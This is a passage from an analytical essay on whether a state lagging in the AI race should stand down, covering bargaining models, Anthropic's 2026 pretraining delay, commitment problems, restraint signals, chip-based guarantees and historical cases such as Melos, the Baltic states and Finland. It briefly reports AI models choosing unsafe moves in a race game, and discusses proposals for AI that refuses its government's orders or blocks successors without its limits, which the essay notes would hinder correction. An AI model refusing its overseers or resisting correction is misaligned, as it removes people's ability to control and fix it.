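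Payments can work if discoveries come slowly, since the laggard can then expect to be paid for a long time. They are most likely to fail when small advances come quickly but transformative AI is still far away. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could instead let the laggard use its technology without explaining how it works, for example through an online service. This would probably work more like a payment, because the laggard would learn little that could help it restart its own programme.

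According to *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In one example, a deal in which the leader shares knowledge and the laggard doesn't race works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking, and a leader three or more ahead has too little to fear from the laggard to keep sharing. When Stafford and Trager make losing the race only a quarter as harmful, the leader refuses to share at any gap, so higher stakes can make a bargain easier to reach.

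This "Goldilocks effect" depends on how valuable ordinary advances in AI are. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up even without a deal, because research costs more than it can expect to gain. If they are worth a great deal, each side gains so much from breaking the deal that they will race however large the gap between them. Current investment suggests that ordinary advances are very valuable, which would make the deal less likely to work between the United States and China.

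Stafford and Trager also tested what happens if one side cannot observe the other. For some parameter values, the deal held even when the laggard could do research in secret, because research was costly and a failure would reveal the secret work. In other cases, the laggard could gain by cheating, so the leader would not agree to share.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a historical example of offering states technology in return for standing down. The superpowers first drafted it as a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons, then added an offer of help with civilian nuclear energy to win over the countries that objected, several of which could have built a bomb within a few years. But some studies have found that states that received such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons later. Sharing AI could have a similar effect, since knowledge that is useful in industry may also help a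 state build the systems it has promised not to build.

Holding the leader to the bargain by threatening to rejoin the race may also reduce the safety that a laggard hopes to gain. The laggard has to stay close enough to make that threat, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close rival makes the leader skimp on safety. If the laggard stayed 0.2 behind and only its own choice kept it out of the race, the leader could not become much more careful than before without risking its lead. If the laggard fell 0.6 behind, the leader could take more care, but the laggard would have far less power to make it keep sharing.

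### Race games with people and AI models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 of the participants they recruited online. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, participants chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

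The company ahead at the end won a large prize, but it could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and that those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

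The opponent's last move had the clearer effect of the two. When the companies were level and the participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80 percent. After a round in which both had played Safe, each additional step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this second result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded participants' first-round choices. Despite the word "drives" in the title, the researchers warn against treating these associations as causes.

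If the patterns are real, they give some support to both parts of the case for standing down. A laggard that withdraws stops taking desperate risks, and the leader no longer has a rival's unsafe moves to copy. But every participant had an opponent throughout the game, so the experiment did not show what a leader does without one. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In a real race everyone would share the damage, which might make people more careful, or less careful because others would bear most of the harm.

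Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same game, extended to as many as five players. In races with three to five players, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 19.7 percent of the time when it was leading and 33.1 percent when it was last. When the instructions gave it a risk-taking character, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63.2 percent) than when last (50.2 percent). Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe more than 80 percent of the time in every position. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players.

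These results are weak evidence about governments. When Pham and colleagues tested one model's understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Still, the reversal is a useful warning that a risk-seeking player, including a government, may keep taking risks when it is ahead.

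### Competition inside the leading country

If China stood down, American companies would still compete with each other. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei puts the usual gap between the top American companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than a year. By his estimates, the leading company's nearest rival is usually another American company.

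Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity. China's withdrawal would then change nothing, since China is not the runner-up. But an American company would probably rather lose to another American company than to China. The formula can allow for this if each rival has its own level of enmity. Suppose that China is 0.2 behind the leader, with an enmity of 0.8, and an American rival is a third as far behind, with an enmity of 0.2. Competition with China would limit the leader's safety to 0.25. If China withdrew, competition with the American rival would still limit it to 0.33, so the risk of disaster would fall only from 75 to 67 percent.

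Competition can sometimes improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's account of a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei says rival companies became much more interested in a practice after a few recruits told them it was why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that a company could set an example without being in first place.

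Anthropic tested how far a leading company can slow down while its rivals are close. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January.

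Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, and investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Its shares rose by almost 16 percent that day, though possibly for other reasons.

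The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this may be slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. He proposed that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days across the industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how such waits would affect when superintelligence arrives. It uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its figures are not an independent check.

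| Measure | What it would delay | Median or central estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
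| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had earlier written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but none of these measures would gain that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop.

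Anthropic made these choices while it had American and Chinese rivals, so they do not show what a company would do without a foreign rival. Amodei's stated reasons for not stopping are more informative. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. If China stood down, the first reason would lose most of its force, but the other two would remain. A leader with these reasons might slow down for longer but still continue towards superintelligence.

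In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing AI down. It describes both companies and countries as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" AI development. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on AI companies to agree safety standards for superintelligence and limit how far it could exceed human intelligence, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

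A government can slow all its companies at once so that none falls behind the others, which no single company can do. It could also merge them into one project, which Armstrong and colleagues think is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, though this would give a few people a great deal of power. After either step, only foreign rivals could take advantage of the slowdown. It would then be far more valuable for a lagging foreign rival to withdraw than it is while American companies race one another.

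Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, it would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing the race. With China out of the race, American development could slow down for years if the government required it.

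The leader can gain some of this time even if no one submits. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced work to steal. The more Chinese progress depends on American models, the less the United States needs to wait for China to stand down before slowing its own companies.

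China's standing down would make AI much safer only if Washington then restrained American AI companies. A government that submitted for the sake of safety would therefore need to bargain for limits on the leader's AI programme and a way to verify them, as well as for its own protection.

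## Whether a dominant power can bind itself

To persuade a rival to stand down, a leader would have to promise to limit its own AI programme and leave the rival's government alone. The rival may doubt these promises because the leader would later be strong enough to break them. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and they studied it as a cause of war long before anyone applied it to AI.

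### A bargain that stops being worth keeping

War is wasteful, so two governments that can foresee its likely result should both prefer to settle on terms that reflect that result. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to settle. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain they would both like. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several such failures of trust to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

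Suppose a leader and a laggard divide benefits worth 100 a year, and a war would destroy a fifth of them for good. The leader has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the winner takes what is left. Fighting is then worth 48 a year to the leader (60 percent of 80) and 32 to the laggard. Both prefer peace to war if the laggard gets between 32 and 52, so they might agree on 45.

The leader's AI then improves until it has a 95 percent chance of winning. Fighting is now worth 76 to the leader, so it has no reason to settle for the 55 it accepted earlier.

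| Situation | Leader's chance of winning a war | What fighting is worth to the leader | What the laggard might keep in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 48 | 32 to 52 |
| Later, if both continue their AI programmes | 75% | 60 | 20 to 40 |
| Later, if the laggard stands down | 95% | 76 | 4 to 24 |

A laggard that stands down can count on 24 a year at most, which is less than the 32 it could expect from fighting at once. The promise of 45 makes no difference, because the laggard knows that the leader would break it. In Powell's model, if both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

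Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the benefits that war destroys. With *d* at 0.2, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If the laggard keeps its programme, the leader's chance rises by only 15 points and a peaceful bargain can survive. If it stands down, the chance rises by 35 points.

If a war would destroy at least half of the benefits, no shift in power is large enough to satisfy the formula. A laggard facing nuclear war would therefore give way, but the leader would also gain less by using force, which would limit its demands. An AI advantage that let the leader disarm its rival with little destruction would remove that limit.

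Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. This can happen even when the rival has no bad intentions. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia might have liked to promise not to press too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia could have pursued a more assertive policy there and Austria would have had to accept it, so the promise would hardly have been worth making.

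### Why submission is a hard case

Most concessions barely change a state's ability to defend itself, but a state that closes its AI programme gives up a source of power. Fearon illustrates this kind of concession with Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and their refusal led to the Winter War.

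Conceding a little at a time doesn't solve the problem. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which territory gives its owner military strength and each small transfer shifts the balance only slightly. The states never fight, because the stronger one always demands the most that the weaker will give up without fighting. A laggard that closed its laboratories one by one might likewise never reach a point where resisting seemed better than closing the next one.

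States that deal with each other repeatedly can often enforce a promise by threatening to stop cooperating. Fearon explains why this fails when one betrayal can be final, using the example of two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live as neighbours, neither can punish the other after being killed. A state that had permanently lost its independence would likewise be unable to punish the dominant power for breaking its promises.

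Fearon does mention a remedy, which is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. It may have reason to do so if this prevents an attack. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI leader could similarly share chips or models, but it has the most reason to do so while the laggard could still attack or return to the race.

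How serious these problems are depends on how far AI would shift the balance of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence. But according to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon himself thinks AGI will not upend the nuclear age. If he is right, a leader's promises would be easier to enforce, but a laggard would have less reason to submit. Perry World House adds that governments act on what they believe about AGI, so a mistaken fear of dominance could still be dangerous.

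### Restraint and the four kinds of costly signal

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the most detailed study of how the United States might make such a promise believable. Its aim is to reduce the risk that a frightened rival attacks before the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage. Under a policy of restraint, the United States would commit not to "trample" other countries, meaning not to use AI to threaten their survival. A state that submitted would need at least this promise, and probably others, since the dominant power could respect its survival and still dictate its trade or foreign policy.

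Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The *power-shift problem* is that today's evidence and penalties may mean little once the United States is far stronger. A trillion-dollar fine would hurt now, but perhaps not after AI had multiplied the size of the economy. The *type-shift problem* is that the government's aims may change, because new people take office or the same people grow more ambitious as they get closer to dominance. A rival might sensibly assume the worst, since no official has ever held that much power.

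Their appendix gives a condition for the type-shift problem. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, *c* the cost of war to the rival and *V* the harm the rival would suffer if trampled. The rival holds back only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If being trampled would be five times as bad as war, the rival can tolerate at most a 20 percent chance that the government turns aggressive.

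A government can try to prove its sincerity by making a sacrifice. Patell and Guest consider four kinds, which scholars first studied mainly as ways to make threats believable.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Only if the cost is at least as large as the gain from dominance |
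| Sunk | Immediately, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| Reducible | Immediately, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Leaving assets with a third party | Only if the cost is at least as large as the gain from dominance |

Sunk and instalment costs don't make the leader's promise credible, because the leader incurs them whether or not it keeps the promise. An aggressive government has more reason to incur them than a restrained one, since avoiding an early war gives it the chance to dominate later.

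Penalties that depend on the dominant power's behaviour can restrain it, but they have to be enormous. A penalty of 60 will not stop an aggressive government that values dominance at 100. Loss of reputation would probably be far too small a penalty, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

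Even a large enough penalty would not normally reveal what the leader wants, because in the basic version of the model an aggressive government always copies the signal that a restrained one would send. Patell and Guest find one exception, in which the penalty is very large and the aggressive government would rather fight early than hold an advantage it could not use. Otherwise, a laggard should judge a promise by the penalty for breaking it, not by the leader's willingness to make it.

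### Removing the option

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling impossible or extremely difficult. The United States could build AI that lacked the abilities needed for trampling, such as the ability to design decisive new weapons. Or it could build AI that had these abilities but refused to use them against other countries, even if the US government ordered it to.

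Tom Davidson of Forethought recommends that, if the United States looks set for total dominance, middle powers first ask it to pause or slow down. He says they should also ask that any superintelligence refuse to crush them. Davidson thinks agreeing need not be a big sacrifice for the United States, which could still become as rich as it liked.

No developer can yet offer such a guarantee. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its safety training. Another government would have to confirm that every known system had the right limits and that no secret system existed. Even an AI that refused to attack anyone might make scientific discoveries that people later turned into weapons.

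The guarantee would also have to pass from each AI system to the next, since AI helps build its own successors. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help create a successor that lacks the same limits. But people need to be able to change an AI's goals if it starts to go wrong, and this arrangement would deliberately make that harder. Someone could also use the technique to lock in bad principles.

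### What a government could do now

Several weaker measures need no technical breakthrough. Diplomacy is the easiest, and regular meetings would let other governments watch for changes in American aims. But a government can give private assurances without meaning them, so they prove little by themselves.

AI companies already write model specifications, documents that set out how they want their systems to behave. The United States could have its developers add a provision on respecting other countries' sovereignty, which it has promised to do in the UN Charter. It could also require public notice before anyone removed the provision, keep records of any model without it and limit who could use those models. These rules would make a breach slower and more embarrassing, but a determined government could evade them.

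Institutional checks could also help. A president could appoint officials with a record of respecting sovereignty, though those officials might change their minds once they had more power. New weapons developed with AI might fall under Special Access Programs, the Defense Department's arrangements for its most sensitive secrets. In some of these programs, the department can withhold information from all but a few members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest ending the department's power to do this for weapons derived from AI.

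Congress could demand a say before any first strike, an attack designed to prevent retaliation. American presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without its approval. New legislation would need careful wording, because an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Congress would also need to hear about covert operations in advance, but current law allows presidents to delay some of those reports.

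Patell and Guest think that any one of these measures would probably be inadequate, but that several together might reassure a rival. Some could also backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly announced rules for revolutionary AI weapons, other governments might conclude that it was about to have them. All the institutional checks also depend on Americans being willing to restrain their own government for the sake of foreigners, and a later government could repeal them.

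### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also make more ambitious proposals, which are speculative and which they think the United States is very unlikely to accept today. One is for the United States to place something valuable in escrow with a third party and lose it if it breaks its promise. Money would be a poor choice, because AI might make a rich country so much richer that it wouldn't care about the loss. A temporary deposit would be no better if the United States could wait until the deposit was returned and then attack.

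AI chips might work better. The United States could keep many of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked another country, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to recapture the chips by force, but it would then have to strike the victim and the host at the same time. But the deposit would have to be very large, and American politicians would be reluctant to approve it.

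An "active shield", an idea the engineer Eric Drexler discussed in 1987, is a weapon that can only defend. It might fire only after detecting an enemy attack, but its owner could try to fake an attack, and an enemy could try to hide a real one. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, since it would only need to detect its own location. Shields would reassure a rival only if they made up much of the American arsenal and the United States had no secret stock of ordinary weapons.

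The United States could also set up an automatic penalty, such as a switch that would cut power to its military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly. After a complaint of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a rival might forge evidence of a first strike to trigger the switch and disable American forces. If officials could override the switch to prevent this, they could also override it during a real American first strike.

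### Guarantees built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how their owner had used them and block forbidden uses. It distinguishes two promises that such chips might support. A *sovereignty guarantee* would let the leader pull ahead as long as it did not threaten other states' security. A *balance-of-power guarantee* would stop it from getting too far ahead.

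Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader might promise not to develop technologies that could defeat other states' nuclear deterrents. Inspectors know how to look for some of these technologies, such as advanced missile defences, which an earlier treaty restricted. But they would have to monitor a country's entire research system to rule out technologies that nobody has thought of yet. The leader could also promise to deploy only defensive weapons, and specially designed chips might prevent a drone from joining an attack. Aarne and Petrie count such chips among the most speculative ideas in their report.

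A balance-of-power guarantee could take several forms:

- limits on the computing power that each state uses to train AI or has in its data centres;
- a requirement to share leading models by installing them on other states' secure chips, where the developer could not withdraw them and the users could not copy them;
- a mutual veto that lets each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing;
- a joint international project that does all frontier development.

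Some of these would be easier to verify, but the leader would have to give up much of its advantage.

Both kinds of guarantee require states to trust the chips. Rivals could design the processor together, or each could supply its own and have the chip lock unless the two processors' results matched. Inspectors would monitor the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding one of 1,000 sabotaged chips, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 100. A large secret training project would need many sabotaged chips, whereas a thief might need only one to steal a powerful model. Patell and Guest note that the technology could still take several years to develop.

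Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer a sovereignty guarantee and laggards to prefer a balance of power. A laggard that accepts a sovereignty guarantee may be too weak to demand new protections when some unforeseen weapon appears. They therefore think a laggard may want to use its military and economic leverage early to press for a balance of power. A balance of power would be hard to reconcile with full submission, since the laggard would keep access to the best AI and perhaps a veto over the leader's work.

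### Certain and uncertain dominance

Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very difficult if a rival is sure that the United States wants to use a decisive strategic advantage and will gain one. It becomes more feasible if the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would abuse it. The reassurance also doesn't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up later.

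Suppose a rival gives each of these three things a 60 percent chance, assuming the ones before it come true. It then sees about a 22 percent risk of being trampled. If it would attack at any risk above 20 percent, the United States only has to reduce the chance that it would abuse its power from 60 to 50 percent, which lowers the overall risk to 18 percent. If the rival were certain of American dominance, the United States would have to reduce the chance of abuse from 60 to 20 percent.

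This is discouraging for a state considering submission, because standing down makes the leader's dominance more certain. If standing down raised the United States' chance of gaining the advantage from 60 to 90 percent, the overall risk would go back up from 18 to 27 percent, even though American intentions had not changed. A government also needs more reassurance to give up its means of defence than to refrain from starting a war, since even a state that distrusts its rival has reason to avoid the damage of war.

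In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the American research organisation RAND gives reasons to doubt that anyone will gain complete dominance. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to make new products. There would then be no single moment when one country could disarm the rest.

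On that basis, Mazarr proposes a strategy of "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI progress, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society harder to damage. Mazarr considers this last measure the most important, and it would include dispersing data centres, securing infrastructure and preserving the ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

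Mazarr accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Under this strategy, each side can risk believing the other because it could survive being wrong. Part of that confidence comes from continued investment, which a state that stood down would give up. It could still protect its infrastructure and keep a means of retaliation, but these might not be enough if AI progress turned out to be sudden.

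### What to ask for before standing down

A state that means to submit should secure its guarantees before it closes its programme. It could reasonably ask for:

- chips on its own territory and copies of the leader's best models to run on them, since the cut-off of June 2026 showed how quickly access to an online service can end;
- the right to keep any nuclear deterrent it has, with limits on weapons and defences that could defeat it;
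- inspection of the leader's known AI systems and a search for secret data centres, which would also help to verify any promised safety limits;
- a large deposit of the leader's own computing power in a place the leader does not control;
- laws and model specifications that protect its sovereignty, with public notice before anyone changes them.

With existing technology, the leader could supply chips and models, accept limits on missile defences and pass new laws. Thorough inspection would need better tools, as would models that other states can run but not copy. The most useful measures available now are those that leave the weaker state with something of its own, because laws and specifications would mainly give it warning of a breach.

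At each stage of the exchange, the laggard could close part of its programme only after the leader had delivered the guarantees due at that stage. The last stage is the most dangerous, because the laggard then gives up its remaining ability to return to the race. It should keep that ability unless the protections it has already received would survive a hostile government in the leading state.

A near-equal rival might obtain most of this list, but a middle power would probably have to settle for much less. In either case, the leader's agreement would be weak evidence of its intentions, since an aggressive government would sign too. If the leader refused even limits that were easy to meet and reverse, that would be stronger evidence, and a good reason not to stand down.

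## What happened to states that relied on a stronger power

If a stronger state keeps a promise only while it has a reason to, past bargains between unequal states should show which reasons worked. The table compares several well-known cases. None involves a near-equal rival standing down from a race, so they are a better guide for middle powers than for China. Most are famous because something dramatic happened, while small states that deferred to a neighbour for decades without incident get much less attention.

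| State | What it gave up | What the stronger power promised or offered | What restrained the stronger power | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melos, 416 BC | Nothing, since it refused | It could keep its land if it paid tribute | Nothing | Athens destroyed it |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 1939 | Sites for military bases | Respect for their sovereignty | Very little | Annexation in 1940, independence again in 1991 |
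| Finland, 1948 | Some freedom in foreign policy | Non-interference | The likely cost of another war | Democracy survived under constraint |
| West Germany, Japan and South Korea | Nuclear weapons | Defence against attack | Its need for allies against a rival | The protection has lasted |
| Taiwan | Nuclear weapons | Defence against attack | The same need, until the 1970s | It lost its treaty but still gets American arms |
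| Ukraine, 1994 | Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil | Respect for its borders | Fear of sanctions and isolation | Russia invaded in 2014 and 2022 |
| Libya, 2003 | Its weapons programmes | Trade and normal relations | Little, once a revolt began | Its government fell in 2011 |

### Melos, the Baltic states and Finland

During its war with Sparta, Athens sent a fleet to the small neutral island of Melos and demanded its submission. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenians called their terms moderate, since the Melians would keep their land and pay tribute. The Melians refused, hoping that the gods and their Spartan kinsmen would help them. Sparta sent no army, and the Melians surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and settled the island themselves.

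Melos shows how badly refusing to submit can end when the stronger side is willing to destroy a state and no ally comes. It also shows that the consequences of submitting depend on how long the domination lasts. Athens lost the war in 404 BC, only about twelve years after it destroyed Melos, and the Spartans brought the surviving Melians home. If Melos had submitted, its subjection would probably have been short, because Athens had a rival strong enough to defeat it.

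The Baltic states gave way to Soviet demands. In August 1939, Hitler and Stalin secretly divided eastern Europe between them, and a month later the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia. The Estonian government saw no hope of outside help and signed a ten-year pact. According to the Press Association's *Soviet Pact Imposed on Estonia*, a newspaper report from the day of the signing, each country would help the other if a European great power attacked, and the pact would not affect sovereign rights or economic systems. Eesti.ca, an Estonian site, reports that Estonia insisted on limiting the number of Soviet soldiers, eventually to 25,000, and that the bases remained Estonian territory under Estonian law. A confidential protocol, translated in the journal Lituanus, set up a joint commission with equal representation to resolve problems.

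These safeguards did not help, because even the agreed number of Soviet soldiers was larger than Estonia's peacetime army. Latvia and Lithuania signed similar pacts in October. In June 1940, while France was collapsing, Moscow accused all three countries of breaking the pacts and demanded new governments and unlimited entry for its troops. It then staged elections and annexed the countries in August. They had given up much of their ability to resist these demands when they accepted the bases.

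The United States refused to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, and more than 50 countries did the same, according to *Statement by U.S. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton on 70th Anniversary* (Clinton, 2010). The refusal did not free anyone or stop the Soviet Union from deporting tens of thousands of people, but it allowed Baltic diplomatic missions to keep working abroad through the occupation and gave the three countries a continuous legal claim to statehood. The Latvian parliament, the Saeima (2020), credits that claim with helping them to restore independence in 1991.

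Finland received similar demands in the autumn of 1939 and refused them. In the Winter War that followed, it lost about 25,000 soldiers and a tenth of its territory, but the Soviet army suffered far heavier losses and never occupied the country. Finland fought the Soviet Union again from 1941 to 1944, this time alongside Germany, and lost. In a 1948 treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union, Finland promised to resist any attack by Germany or its allies on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory, with Soviet help if both governments agreed it was needed. Each country also promised not to interfere in the other's internal affairs.

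Moscow interfered anyway, but within limits. In 1958 it recalled its ambassador and held up trade until a Finnish coalition that it disliked resigned. Finnish politicians and newspapers learned to avoid criticising the Soviet Union. But Finland kept its elections, market economy and army, and Moscow gave back its one remaining base there in 1956. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Finland replaced the treaty, and it later joined the European Union and NATO, the American-led military alliance.

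Finland is probably the best evidence that life under a stronger power's influence can be nearly as good as independence. But it accepted that influence only after showing that conquering it would mean heavy losses. The fate of the Baltic states also suggests that the Finns were right in 1939 to fear that one concession would lead to another. The comparison does not prove that fighting saved Finland, which was larger and harder to invade than the Baltic states. Moscow may also have feared that occupying Finland would push neutral Sweden towards the West.

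### American allies without the bomb

The United States' Cold War allies agreed only to forgo nuclear weapons of their own, and relied on American protection.

West Germany made the first such promise. In 1954, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer renounced developing nuclear weapons on West German territory as a condition for joining NATO and rebuilding an army, according to *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024). The United States stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there, along with so many nuclear weapons that its ambassador, George McGhee, called West Germany "actually the Third Largest Nuclear Country in the World", in a remark quoted by the National Security Archive.

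Even this did not fully reassure West German leaders. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy studied the country's interest in the bomb from 1954 to 1969. Miller (2016) summarises Gerzhoy's theory in *Article Review 50*. A threatened ally can never be certain its patron will stay, so it wants both a guarantee and a bomb. To change this, the patron has to threaten to leave if the ally keeps pursuing the bomb and promise to stay if it stops. This works only if the ally depends heavily on the patron for its defence.

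American records show that in September 1962 President Kennedy told the British defence minister that the United States might have to "haul out" of Europe if Germany began a nuclear weapons programme. But the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* also includes an American intelligence estimate from June 1963 that found no sign that West Germany planned an independent nuclear force. The American embassy thought some leaders kept the possibility at the back of their minds. American pressure may therefore have prevented a programme from starting, which is easier than ending one.

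The terms of American protection also changed with the president. Eisenhower did not object to a West German bomb, but Kennedy strongly opposed one. He supported a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, which would have given West Germany a limited say over nuclear weapons. Johnson's administration later dropped the plan, and Miller thinks this did much to revive West German interest in the bomb. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969.

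Ladha's *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) finds that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also took steps towards nuclear weapons despite American guarantees. South Korea began its programme in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw a division. Washington pressed it to stop between 1974 and 1976, but South Korea kept violating nuclear safeguards into the early 1980s, according to Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018). In 1977, when President Carter was planning to withdraw all ground troops, a South Korean nuclear scientist asked the American ambassador for the same "nuclear umbrella" that Japan had. South Korea already had one, but the scientist evidently didn't feel protected by it. Carter later abandoned the withdrawal.

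Taiwan's experience is more worrying for a weaker state. The United States stopped Taiwan's nuclear weapons work in the 1970s, then recognised the government in Beijing and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980. In 1988 it shut down a revived Taiwanese programme, although it no longer had a treaty obligation to defend the island. Taiwan gave up its nuclear weapons programme and lost the formal US defence guarantee, though it still governs itself and the United States still sells it weapons.

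### How well guarantees worked

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) compared many states statistically and examined South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s as a case study. They concluded that security guarantees make states significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

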